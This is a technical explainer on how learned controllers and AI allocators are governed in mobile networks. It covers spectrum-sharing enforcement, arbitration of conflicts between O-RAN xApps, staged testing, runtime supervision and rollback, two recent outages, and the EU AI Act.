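A conservative model can waste a lot of spectrum. *Sensing and Stopping Interfering Secondary Users* (Weldegebriel, Hellbourg and colleagues, 2025) calculates the margin needed under one common channel model. If interference may exceed the limit 5 per cent of the time, the plan needs a margin of 16 dB above the average, and if only 0.01 per cent of the time, 37 dB. The extra 21 dB makes the area where nobody else may transmit 25 times larger.

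StopSec uses a smaller margin and quickly stops the devices that interfere. Each device picks a random 26-bit pseudonym and sends it by switching one narrow part of its signal on and off in a known pattern. The protected receiver can read this pattern from the received power alone, even when the rest of the signal is too weak to decode. It then writes the pseudonym, time, place and frequency to a shared database. Devices check the database regularly and leave the channel if they find their own pseudonym there.

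Weldegebriel and colleagues tested StopSec outdoors with four rooftop radios 330 to 590 metres apart. It could stop an interfering device in under 150 milliseconds, or within a few seconds when the device's signal was 10 dB below the receiver's noise. It also worked with three devices interfering at once. The pseudonym took up at most 1.5 per cent of the bandwidth.

StopSec acts only after interference has occurred, so it suits receivers that can tolerate a short disturbance. It also needs at least one device strong enough to identify. Signals from twenty devices, each 15 dB below the noise, add up to only 2 dB below it, but each is too weak to meet the 10 dB threshold used in the tests. The naval limit is meant for this kind of total from many distant stations. A warship would also have to write its location and frequency to a shared database, which would defeat the purpose of the rules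 that keep such information out of the SAS. StopSec fits a radio telescope or a fixed microwave link better.

### Proving that the allocation was correct

An operator whose station has to leave the channel can't easily check the decision, because the SAS company keeps its algorithm secret and the calculation uses confidential data about competitors' stations. zkSAS, the system by Purbasha and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

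One set of proofs shows that an allocation meets the rules, for example that no two licensees in a county have the same channel and that total interference stays below a threshold. Each suspended station also receives a proof that the interference contributions are in the right order, that the total up to the cutoff is within the threshold, that adding one more station would exceed it, and that the suspended station comes after the cutoff. In tests on a small blockchain network, checking a move-list proof took about a second whether the list covered 50 or 500 grants. Producing a proof took longer as the number of stations grew.

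The proofs cover the allocation, not how it was found, so an SAS could use a neural network and still prove that its allocation obeys the rules. However, the SAS's secret inputs include the predicted contributions and the threshold. It could therefore produce a valid proof even if it underestimated the contributions, left out a station or used a threshold of −140 dBm instead of −144 dBm. An auditor would need the SAS to commit publicly to the threshold and to contributions calculated by the reference model. This would fix most of the problem, but the proof would still be only as accurate as the propagation model.

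### An audit trail for enforcement

Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri (2026), in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement*, propose recording the reasons for each enforcement decision. Their prototype, SPECTRA-GOV, stores protected users' interference limits in a versioned, tamper-evident registry. The prototype adds up the interference at each protected user and suspends the largest contributors until the total is within the limit. A log links each suspension to the rule, the registry entry and every operator's contribution, so a regulator could tell whether a wrong suspension came from a bad calculation or an outdated entry.

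In tests on 10,000 simulated scenarios in each of seven classes, the prototype protected the incumbents in every scenario where frequencies did not overlap and interference was impossible by design. The protection rate was 99.47 per cent when most operators overlapped with the incumbent, and 90 per cent when a transmitter covering the incumbent's whole band was within about 2 kilometres.

In a separate comparison with strong overlap, suspending only the largest contributors protected the incumbent every time and let operators transmit in 89.43 per cent of cases. A rule that treated all operators alike gave them access in 99.53 per cent of cases, with 99.91 per cent protection. An ordinary dynamic SAS with the same selective rule matched SPECTRA-GOV, so Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri claim only the link between rules, decisions and records as new, not the allocation algorithm. The propagation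 model is simplified and the interference limits are test values, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a real band would be protected.

With a learned allocator, such a log would show which limit applied and how much each station contributed, but not why the neural network chose one station over another. An operator whose stations repeatedly lost out might ask for that explanation.

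## When several controllers act on the same network

Controllers inside one operator's network can also break a limit together, even if each respects it alone. Suppose the port's slice needs 24 Mbit/s while the cranes' cameras are running, and has 40 resource blocks. An energy-saving xApp wants to halve the transmit power, and a slicing xApp wants to lend ten of the blocks to broadband users. With the signal, interference and noise from the earlier example of cells A and B, the slice can carry:

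| Transmit power | Blocks | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 37.2 Mbit/s |
| Half | 40 | 26.0 Mbit/s |
| Full | 30 | 27.9 Mbit/s |
| Half | 30 | 19.5 Mbit/s |

Each xApp checks its own change against the latest measurements, and either change alone would be safe, but together they leave the slice 4.5 Mbit/s short. A safety layer or a proof that covers only one of the xApps would not catch this. If the xApps acted far enough apart in time, the second xApp's measurements would include the effect of the first change. But reports can arrive several decisions late, so two xApps that act every 100 milliseconds can easily rely on the same outdated data.

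### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

A conflict is direct when two applications set the same parameter to different values. For example, an energy-saving xApp might request less power in a cell while a coverage xApp requests more. The later command replaces the earlier one, but the application that sent the earlier command receives no notification. It detects no improvement and repeats its request in the next cycle, so the power can swing back and forth indefinitely.

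In an indirect conflict, applications set different parameters that affect the same performance measure. For example, antenna tilt and the handover offset, which shifts the point where a phone changes cells, both move the boundary between two cells. If one application adjusts the tilt while another adjusts the offset, each may correct for the other's changes.

An implicit conflict arises when changing a parameter has an effect that nobody had linked to it, so the conflict shows up only in operation. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, gives the example of an energy-saving xApp that switches off one of a cell's carriers. This leaves the cell with fewer resource blocks, and the xApp responsible for service quality detects falling throughput but not its cause.

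*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts subtle. The difference depends largely on what the operator already knows. The crane example is an indirect conflict if someone has recorded that power and blocks both affect the slice's data rate, and an implicit one if nobody has. Software can check a recorded link before an action takes effect, but it can detect an unrecorded link only from the damage that results.

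Conflicts can also arise between layers, which *COMIX* (2025) calls vertical conflicts. An rApp might cap a cell's power for the night, and an xApp might raise it again long before the rApp next checks. Applications on two different RICs can also conflict, for instance over neighbouring cells, and Wadud, Sinha and colleagues found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between RICs.

Before O-RAN, automatic functions for handover and load balancing in 4G networks already worked against each other, but a single vendor had usually written all of them and could list their interactions in advance. An O-RAN operator may run applications from several vendors without access to their code.

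### How the RIC handles a conflict

O-RAN reserves a place in the RIC for a conflict mitigation function, which works in three steps:

1. It detects the conflict. For a direct one, it compares each new command with recent commands for the same parameter and cell. For an indirect one, it needs tables of which application controls which parameter, and which parameters affect which measures.
2. It decides which request prevails, or finds a compromise.
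3. It sends the chosen command to the base station and blocks the others.

The last step works only if every command passes through the function on its way to the base station. Slides from the O-RAN Software Community also describe an approach in which an xApp requests guidance from the conflict manager before it acts, but this prevents conflicts only among applications that make the request.

The specifications give little guidance on how to decide. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that they leave open which limits must always hold, which targets to sacrifice first, what to send to the base station if the decision takes too long, and what to tell the applications afterwards. Each of the schemes below answers some of these questions.

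### Always favouring one application

The simplest scheme gives one application permanent priority. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested it over the air with one cell, two slices and three phones. Two xApps set the slices' shares of the blocks every 10 seconds. One favoured slice A according to how many phones were using it, and the other always split the blocks evenly.

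While each slice had one phone, both xApps requested an even split. When a third phone joined slice A, the first xApp requested 58 per cent of the blocks for that slice, while the second still requested 50. Without mitigation, the base station applied the most recent command. In one run, a phone's throughput swung between roughly 10 and 24 Mbit/s. With mitigation, the RIC detected the conflict and always rejected the second xApp's command.

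Sultana and colleagues ran the test ten times each way. The average standard deviation of downlink throughput fell by 78 per cent, from 2.964 to 0.649 Mbit/s. Mean throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s, but single runs ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbit/s, so the rise may be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a RIC can intercept and block commands on a real radio link. It is weaker evidence for the value of arbitration, because the second xApp's commands went through only when they matched the first one's, so uninstalling the second xApp should have given the same stability. The swings are also larger than the two formulas can explain. The formulas would have moved the slice with one phone between 42 and 50 per cent of the blocks, which changes its capacity by a fifth, but the observed swings were more than a factor of two. Something else, perhaps the way the base station software reacts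 to changing quotas, probably amplified the conflict.

Fixed priority works for the port if the crane slice's application always ranks first, but it works poorly for energy saving because the energy-saving application is overruled in every conflict, even when cutting power would have harmed no one.

### Predicting the damage before deployment

An operator could instead find out in advance how badly two applications would clash. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, do this without running the applications together. They record each one alone and then mix the two records, giving more weight to the application that acts more often. If application i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

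wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂ + …)

An application that acts every 2 seconds therefore gets a weight of 5/6 when paired with one that acts every 10 seconds. Suppose the crane slice misses its target 1 per cent of the time under the first application alone and 13 per cent under the second alone. The prediction for the pair is 3 per cent. If the operator swapped the two intervals, the prediction would be 11 per cent, so the calculation can also help the operator choose how often each application may act.

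The method assumes that each command stands until the next one, and that neither application changes its behaviour because of the other. The weights also have to reflect the exact timing of the commands. If both applications act once a second but one always follows the other by 0.2 seconds, the later command is in force 80 per cent of the time.

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested the method on the Colosseum emulator with one base station and three devices. An energy-saving xApp cut each slice's blocks in steps of three while a throughput xApp raised them in the same steps. They compared the predicted and measured distributions by the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap:

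| Energy saver acts every | Throughput app acts every | Gap for blocks | Gap for throughput | Gap for queued data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 s | 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 s | 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

A gap of 0.45 means that, for some number of blocks, the prediction of how often the slice had that many or fewer was off by 45 percentage points. The energy saver caused this error by reacting to the other application. It always leaves enough blocks for current requests and moves in small steps, so the slice rarely reached the low allocations in its solo record. Averaged over the whole range, the errors were at most 0.12.

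Throughput was easier to predict, partly because the conflict hardly affected it. The three devices requested only 2, 1 and 0.5 Mbit/s, so the applications' block allocations could differ widely with little effect on service. In a busy cell, the same conflict would affect service more. Learned controllers also respond to the current network state, which weakens the assumption that they behave as they did alone.

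### Weighing both requests

A RIC can also look for a setting between the two requests. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated an energy-saving xApp that asks for a transmit power of 10 dBm (10 milliwatts) and a throughput xApp that asks for 46 dBm (40 watts). The cell has six neighbours, each transmitting at 32 dBm. The RIC tries 21 settings on a digital twin and scores each one as

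total throughput − w × transmit power

where w is the value the operator puts on saving energy. With w = 0.1, the best setting was about 29 dBm, or 0.8 watts.

Raising power did not always raise throughput. Total throughput across the seven cells stayed level at low power, dropped at around 35 to 39 dBm as interference spread to neighbouring cells, and only partly recovered at 46 dBm. The xApp meant to protect throughput would therefore have reduced it, and some compromises did worse than either request.

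COMIX also tests candidate actions on a twin, so Almohammedi and colleagues built a similar scheme that always follows the twin's predictions. This scheme found the best setting when the twin was accurate. When the twin overestimated the neighbours' power by 10 dB, its total throughput was about 53 Mbit/s, against 64 Mbit/s for their own scheme. That scheme keeps a running average of the twin's errors and, once the average passes a threshold, returns to the best setting it has already tried on the live network. Averaged over all the tests, granting every energy-saving request also scored better than always following the twin.

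The margin over the other schemes is probably somewhat overstated. Almohammedi and colleagues picked the error threshold that did best on the same runs they report, and they used one simulator as both the twin and the "live" network. They also assumed that the twin is accurate for the first ten decisions and that the best setting changes slowly, but a setting remembered from a quiet night could be a poor choice during a storm.

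QoS-aware schemes replace the single score with thresholds. One of them, QACM, picks the setting that satisfies as many applications' service targets as possible. Almohammedi and colleagues tested a version of it with two targets, a power of at most 19 dBm and at least 70 per cent of the maximum throughput. It met both every time, while their own scheme met 74 per cent of the targets. Their scheme did better on the energy and throughput score, so the ranking depended on the operator's goal.

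Counting satisfied applications is risky for the port, because an unweighted count favours sacrificing the crane slice if that satisfies two other applications. QACM allows weights for this reason, but the operator then has to choose them, much like the penalty weights in training.

xTRUCE avoids trading important promises against a larger number of minor ones. It never relaxes physical limits or the operator's own rules, such as a guaranteed rate. The applications may only submit targets, and when these cannot all be met, xTRUCE relaxes them in the operator's order of priority. It then reports which targets it missed, by how much, and which limit stood in the way. If the calculation runs late, it sends a standby action that it has already checked.

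This puts the safety check after the arbitration, where it covers the combined action and would have caught the problem in the crane example. In over-the-air tests, Xia and colleagues' system always had a safe action ready within each 100-millisecond interval, even when the full calculation overran. They also let large language models act as xApps and used the reports to correct unrealistic targets. The models left targets unmet in 24 to 29 per cent of rounds, while the comparison versions did so in 79 to 99 per cent.

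"Safe" here means safe under xTRUCE's model of the cell, so a guaranteed rate still depends on accurate channel gains. xTRUCE also covers only conflicts between xApps on one RIC, so an rApp at a higher control level could still conflict with them.

Cinemre (2025) uses a scheduler to decide which xApps should be active, so it doesn't have to arbitrate between them during a conflict. The xApps need no retraining, but the network loses whatever the inactive ones would have contributed.

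### Acting only when confident

Some conflicts do no harm, and others end by themselves. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, therefore add a step between detection and mitigation. It predicts the weakest signal in the cell after both requests take effect, and puts a margin around the prediction using the conformal calibration described earlier. In their simulation, the signal had to stay above −95 dBm and the margin was 3.36 dB, which gives three responses:

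- If the predicted signal is at least −91.64 dBm, even a bad error would leave it above the limit, so both requests go through.
- If it is below −98.36 dBm, even a lucky error would leave it too weak, so the RIC reduces or blocks the power cut.
- In between, the RIC holds back the power cut and waits for the next report. After two such delays, or one second, it mitigates.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz simulated 13 base stations and 117 moving devices, with applications acting every half second. They calibrated the margin on ten random scenarios and tested on twenty others, comparing three policies for a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp that both set transmit power:

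| Policy | Throughput | Radio energy | Decisions with signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.40 Mbit/s | 4,512.7 J | 92.8% |
| Coverage always wins | 76.80 Mbit/s | 4,425.6 J | 78.5% |
| Confidence-based | 80.15 Mbit/s | 4,396.3 J | 58.2% |

The confidence-based policy raised throughput by 4.4 per cent and cut energy use by 0.7 per cent compared with fixed priority. In one test scenario it mitigated 280 conflicts, while fixed priority mitigated all 400, which is the reported saving of 30 per cent.

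That saving depends on whether deferrals count as interventions. The policy let only 19 of the 400 conflicts pass unchanged and deferred another 101. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz do not count deferrals because the radio has not yet carried out the deferred command. But during a deferral, the coverage xApp's power increase goes through and the energy saver's cut does not, just as under fixed priority. If deferrals count, there were 381 interventions against 400, a reduction of less than 5 per cent.

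The statistical guarantee is also narrow. It bounds how often a conflict that the RIC lets through will push the signal below the limit, which never happened in the tests. It does not cover the conflicts that the RIC mitigates, and the signal was below the limit in 58.2 per cent of all decisions. In 30 cases, even blocking every power cut could not bring it back above the limit.

It is also unclear why the confidence-based policy had fewer weak signals than fixed priority, which blocks every conflicting power cut and so would be expected to give a stronger signal and use more energy. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz credit the way their policy manages interventions, but they do not trace the effect to particular decisions. Until someone does, the result justifies little more than trying the method on a testbed.

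Waiting did little harm in this experiment because one request was clearly riskier, and holding it back used only some extra energy. Other conflicts have no such safe default. If the cranes and an emergency service both need the last 20 free blocks, withholding them from both for a second would make the port miss a hundred 10-millisecond deadlines. An operator would have to defer only when the current setting is safe for everyone, and use a priority order for other conflicts.

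### From two applications to a hundred

All these experiments test arbitration on a small scale. Sultana et al. and Brach del Prever et al. each used two xApps and three devices. The confidence-based simulation ran four applications but evaluated the conflict between only two of them. Of the 71 O-RAN papers surveyed by Wadud et al., 41 relied on simulation and 19 used a controller or testbed.

The number of pairs to check grows from 45 with ten applications to 4,950 with a hundred. Some conflicts also arise only when three applications act together. A slice might still meet its service-level agreement under any two of a cut in transmit power, a smaller quota and an influx of users from a neighbouring cell, but not under all three. Profiling applications in pairs would miss this conflict. Merging the controllers into one, or training them together, avoids the problem for a fixed set of applications,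 but the operator has to repeat the training whenever it adds one, and independent vendors may not cooperate.

Evidence is most limited for implicit conflicts. A complete test would have to include detecting an unexpected drop in performance, tracing it to an application, correcting it and confirming that the network recovers. The survey found no paper that does all of this on a testbed.

### Tracing the cause across vendors

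If the crane slice fails as in the opening example, the energy-saving vendor can show that its power cut alone left 26 Mbit/s, and the slicing vendor that its smaller quota alone left 27.9. Undoing either change would restore the service, so both count equally as causes under the usual test of what would have happened without each one. The RIC supplier might add that nobody had entered the link between power and blocks in its tables. A ship in front of the antenna or a rise in traffic can cause the same drop without any conflict between controllers.

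Some tools can narrow down which controllers caused a change in performance. The survey describes a method by Riggio that looks for changes in performance after rApps have acted, ranks the likely causes, and reports shared responsibility when the data cannot separate them. Another system, ORACLE, keeps a ledger that no single vendor controls, recording each proposed change, its predicted effect, the rule that decided the dispute, and the outcome. A decision took 15.4 seconds on average, which is acceptable for many rApps but far too slow for xApps, which would need a faster log.

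A ledger also does not show whether applications reported their predictions truthfully. Many arbitration schemes rely on each application to report its needs, so an application that overstates them can win more disputes. In a five-cell simulation covered by the survey, one function that reported false values reduced overall performance by up to 10 per cent. An operator can compare each application's reported needs and predictions with later network measurements, and give less weight to applications whose reports are regularly wrong.

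## Testing, release and supervision in live networks

No test can cover every combination of controllers, traffic and radio conditions, so a cautious operator introduces a new controller in stages. The operator usually tests it on recorded data, then in a simulator, on a testbed and in shadow mode, where the controller receives live measurements but its decisions have no effect. The controller then manages a few live cells before it manages the rest of the network. From the first live cell onwards, any violation not caught in the earlier stages affects customers.

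The French operator Orange describes its wider automation plans in similar steps. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange's Philippe Ensarguet describes a progression from software that assists staff, to software that recommends actions, to software that acts within defined boundaries and eventually coordinates several parts of the network. Operators have to earn trust at each step.

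### Recorded data and simulators

Testing the controller on recorded data takes the fewest resources. The operator runs the controller on millions of past network states and counts the outputs that break limits the operator can compute exactly, such as the total number of resource blocks or the power cap. The operator can also use these records to train the controller without touching the network, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

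However, the records cannot show the effect of a quota that the old controller never tried. If that quota were smaller, the later records would also be wrong for it, because it would have left packets waiting and changed the next state.

A simulator computes that next state. Engineers can run the controller for simulated weeks and stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a ship blocking the antenna during a burst of crane commands. A digital twin adds the layout and traffic of a specific network. Barker and colleagues note that a controller transfers reliably only if the training environment is both varied and faithful to the real one. A twin fitted closely to a calm month at the port would be faithful but not varied, so a controller could pass all its tests without being tested in a storm.

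### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator does not show violations whose causes its designers left out. For example, a base station sends data to phones during only part of each cycle, and it spends some of that time on control signals. For its 5G configuration, *MORPH* (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of the cycle used for sending to phones at 104/140 and the share of that time left after control signals at 0.86, which leaves 64 per cent of the raw capacity. A simulator that ignored both limits would overstate capacity by 57 per cent, and a controller trained in it might give the cranes 20 blocks when they need 32. Retransmissions and processing delays widen the gap further and are harder to put into a formula.

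Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues tested how much the source of the training data matters. They trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm three times to divide 106 blocks among a low-latency slice, a broadband slice and a slice for simple connected devices. Only the throughput figures differed:

- One controller learned from measurements on OpenAirInterface, open-source software that runs a complete 5G base station. Measuring every combination of blocks and signal quality would have taken too long, so the team measured throughput with all 106 blocks and scaled it down in proportion.
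- Another learned from a fast simulator of the radio link alone, which leaves out the rest of the base station's software.
- The third, MORPH, learned from the average of the two estimates.

All three then ran on OpenAirInterface with the same traffic and signal strengths. MORPH had the lowest latency and clearly fewer SLA violations than the others in a factory scenario, the highest broadband throughput in a stadium scenario, and the most connected devices in a smart city scenario. In exchange, broadband users got less in the factory and the city, where the reward gave them less weight.

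The algorithm was the same each time, so the training data very probably explains the difference. The test provides much less evidence about whether service-level agreements would be met in a busy cell. OpenAirInterface ran with a simulated radio channel that had steady noise and no reflections. Only one user was active at a time, because running several at once overloaded the processor and distorted the measurements. Slices therefore did not compete for blocks, and no neighbouring cell interfered. The latency limit was 400 milliseconds, forty times the port's.

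A learned controller can perform much worse on real radio equipment than in simulation. The SafeSlicing controller, for example, met its latency limit far less often on a testbed.

### What a testbed adds

A testbed can reveal faults anywhere in the control loop. The base station may not provide the measurements the controller needs or accept the kind of command it sends, or the decision may arrive too late. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend testing the time from measurement to action, the signalling load and the frequency of actions, as well as the model's computing time.

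Testbeds are usually too small to reproduce a shortage of blocks. Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues report that one earlier slicing testbed had 50 blocks, at most three devices and a total throughput below 30 Mbit/s. Another had 273 blocks but mostly delivered only about 50 Mbit/s, which they attribute to limited traffic or limits elsewhere in the system. A controller that never runs short of blocks never has to choose between the cranes and the ferry passengers, so good results on such a testbed are little evidence of how it would choose in a shortage.

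### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new controller runs beside the existing one and receives the same live measurements, but its proposals are not applied, so customers are not put at risk. The operator can see whether reports arrive late or incomplete, whether the inputs fall outside the range seen in training, and whether any proposal breaks an explicit limit.

The evidence on latency is partial. Suppose the existing controller gives the cranes 30 blocks and the new one proposes 20. If the cranes never used more than 18 blocks in a slot, 20 would have been enough. If they used 26 in some slots, packets would have had to wait, and the operator can only estimate how long. The operator therefore has to rely on estimates for the intervals in which the SLA would have been at risk.

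Shadow mode also doesn't show the network's response to the controller. The controller's proposed power levels cause no extra interference in neighbouring cells, and the other xApps don't react to its quotas, so a conflict like the one between the energy-saving and slicing xApps would not show up.

### From a few cells to the whole network

A live pilot is the first stage that measures real outcomes, and its results depend on which cells it covers. Suppose a new power controller runs only in cell A from the opening example and doubles A's power. A's user gains 34 per cent at the expense of B's user, but the gain shrinks to 14 per cent once the controller doubles the power in both cells. A pilot that measured only cell A would overstate the gain and miss the harm to B's user, so the operator has to count violations in the neighbouring cells too.

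A short pilot can also miss storms. If a storm reaches the port once every 50 days on average, a two-week pilot has about one chance in four of including one. Adding cells at the same port doesn't improve those odds, because the same storm hits all of them. A longer pilot or cells on different coasts would improve them.

During the wider release, an operator can add cells in waves and keep a comparable group on the old controller. If violations rise only in the cells using the learned controller, the operator can stop before the next wave. A rise in both groups is probably due to traffic or weather. Some faults still appear only near full scale. For instance, several slices may need to fall back on a simpler controller at once, after the operator has already sold the resource blocks that the learned controller saved.

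### What the standards provide

*AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a set of notes on the O-RAN specification, lists two principles that bear on safety. Every model must be trained and tested before deployment, and some of the training must take place offline, even for reinforcement learning. A controller may keep learning while it runs, but the principles rule out learning from scratch on a live network, which Alcaraz and colleagues intended KBRL to do. Neither principle sets a violation rate that a controller must meet in testing.

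3GPP has been adding AI to its 5G specifications since Release 18. By December 2025 it was finishing Release 19 and starting Release 20 (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025, *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*). Its specification for managing AI models is TS 28.105. The European standards body ETSI published version 19.3.0 in October 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). That version is no longer the newest, since *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue) updates the accompanying data model in 3GPP's code repository from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0. The update mainly changes how training requests, reports and models refer to one another, and adds no limit on what a model may do.

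The specification divides a model's life into training, testing, emulation, deployment and use. Emulation means running the model in an imitation of the network before release, and operators may skip it. In 3GPP's vocabulary, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Version 19.3.0 uses them as follows:

| What the management system offers the operator | Wording |
|---|---|
| Test a model on request and report its performance | shall |
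| Set thresholds that trigger retraining | shall |
| Give a confidence score for each decision | shall |
| Evaluate a model's performance while it runs | shall |
| Emulate a model before release | should |
| Limit the settings that reinforcement learning may explore | should |
| Keep a history of a model's decisions | should |
| Identify models that may be harming the network | should |
| Switch a model's decisions on and off | should |

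Even the "shall" items require only that the management system has each function, so an operator could have all the functions and never set a threshold. The ability to switch a model off, which matters most in an emergency, is only recommended.

The sections on reinforcement learning are the most relevant to the port. ETSI warns that exploration can cause unsafe operation and needs to stay within a controlled range. An operator can limit exploration to an area and a time window, and can state how far network performance may drop. For the cranes, exploration might be limited to allocations of 25 to 40 blocks, in one cell, at night. If the controller behaves unexpectedly, possible responses include switching to a method without reinforcement learning, returning to the previous step and ending the process.

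Release 19 doesn't support reinforcement learning in online mode, in which a controller trains continuously on its own live decisions. ETSI explains that such a controller might not go through testing or emulation as separate steps. Operators can still explore on a live network if they collect the results and train on them afterwards.

None of the requirements for training, testing, release or live use guarantees that a constraint will hold. ETSI acknowledges that a model's performance in a live network can be "difficult to predict and guarantee", because the live network differs from the training environment. The test measures ETSI lists, such as accuracy and mean squared error, are averages over many cases. SafeSlice's latency model could pass such a test even though its typical error is too large for the port's limit. Operators can add their own performance requirements, so an operator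 that wants a maximum violation rate would have to write it into the contract.

### Supervising a running controller

Lu and colleagues list runtime monitoring and rollback among the things that a controller trained in simulation needs in production. The simplest monitor is a violation counter. The port's contract allows 86 bad seconds a day, or 3.6 an hour. If the counter shows 18 in the past hour, a full day's allowance would last less than five hours at that rate, and the operator can step in while most of it is left. Each slice needs its own counter, and preferably each crane should have one too, because an average can hide one unusable link.

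A drift alarm can warn that conditions no longer resemble those in training. Suppose an xApp adds a safety margin to its forecasts, and the margin should be too small one time in ten but was too small in 20 of the last 100 forecasts. If the forecasts were independent and the margin still worked, 20 or more misses would occur in about one of every 500 checks, so something has probably changed. By then the slice has already run short 20 times. An alarm on the inputs, such as unusual traffic or signal strength, can go off earlier, but harmless changes such as a festival in town will also set it off. Barker and colleagues suggest that a controller should become more cautious, or hand over control, when conditions depart from its training.

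Limits on how far a parameter may move reduce the damage from a single bad decision. The management functions in TS 28.105 include setting allowed ranges for a model's outputs. An operator could keep the crane quota between 25 and 60 blocks and let it change by at most 2 blocks per decision. If the controller decides every 100 milliseconds, a faulty cut from 30 to 25 takes three decisions, which gives the supervisor a little time. But a necessary increase from 30 to 50 takes ten decisions, or one second, which is far too long for the cranes. Limiting cuts more strictly than increases would suit the cranes better.

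Automatic rollback restores an earlier model or switches to a controller that doesn't use learning. ETSI describes both as responses to a model that harms the network, and says they should not interrupt service. The rollback trigger needs a clear threshold and a waiting period so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. An earlier model may also be a poor choice if conditions have changed since the operator replaced it.

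Human approval works only for infrequent decisions. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day, so people can approve a new model version, a wider range for a parameter or a new policy from an rApp, but not each allocation.

### What operators report

Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company wants to move from separate automation projects towards increasingly autonomous networks while keeping human approval for critical changes. How well this protects the network depends on which changes count as critical, and a change that looks routine can do the most harm.

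Blackman (2026) reports in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* that Rakuten Mobile in Japan and T-Mobile use closed-loop systems within guardrails that people define. In these systems, software measures the network and acts on the result. Such guardrails suit fast controllers better than case-by-case approval, because software can check every action against them.

The Finnish operator Elisa says AI automation has reduced its network incidents by more than 80 per cent (Tomás (2026), *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). Like the other accounts, this is the company's own description. An incident count also doesn't measure whether a network met its service-level agreements. If a network goes from 100 incidents of 5 minutes each to 20 incidents of 30 minutes each, the count drops by 80 per cent, but total downtime rises from 500 to 600 minutes.

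### Two outages and their causes

Weak control over network changes can cause outages, as two recent cases show. Both outages followed planned changes by engineers, and neither investigation found a learned controller at fault.

In the early hours of 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added new equipment to the live network during routine maintenance. The equipment had a configuration error, according to the FCC's July 2024 report. Within three minutes the network entered a protective mode that disconnected every device. The outage lasted at least 12 hours, blocked more than 92 million calls and prevented more than 25,000 emergency calls to 911.

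The FCC found that AT&T had skipped the peer review its own procedures required, and that its laboratory tests had missed the error. AT&T undid the change in about two hours, but service took much longer to return because millions of phones tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the systems that register them. Automatic rollback of a learned controller could have the same problem if the controller's mistake had already disconnected users. Because a failure can spread so quickly, a staged release also needs to confine any fault to the cells being tested. A pilot in ten cells protects the rest of the network only if the controller's commands can't reach beyond those cells. Software can also enforce peer review by refusing any change that lacks a second engineer's signature.

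On 18 September 2025, during a firewall upgrade at the Australian operator Optus, calls to the Triple Zero emergency number began to fail in several states and territories. The outage lasted more than 13 hours and has been linked to at least two deaths. An independent review by Kerry Schott, which Optus published that December, found that 455 of 605 emergency calls did not get through. Schott found that engineers had followed the wrong procedure for the upgrade and missed warning signs in the checks afterwards.

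Ordinary calls continued to work, so Optus's general monitoring raised no alarm, and the company learned of the failure from customers. If the network had carried ten million other calls in that time, the failed emergency calls would have been about 0.005 per cent of the total, although they were 75 per cent of emergency calls. A supervisor that monitors a learned controller's effect on total traffic could similarly miss a failure of the port's slice. The supervisor needs a separate alarm for each service that must not fail, and regular test calls or test packets for services that are idle most of the time.

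## What law and contracts require of operators

Telecoms and spectrum law mostly regulate outcomes, so an operator breaks the same rules whether a learned controller or an engineer blocks emergency calls or exceeds a licensed power limit. The EU also has a law specifically for AI, the AI Act of 2024, but its strictest duties will probably not apply to most controllers that allocate radio resources.

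### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure such as public mobile networks. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change, since it may give a learned controller new weights every few weeks while leaving its design the same.

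Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. For critical infrastructure, the developer can assess its own compliance without an outside body. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so it would not limit the share of late packets even for a high-risk slicing controller. Technical standards may add detail, but only one of those the Commission requested, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

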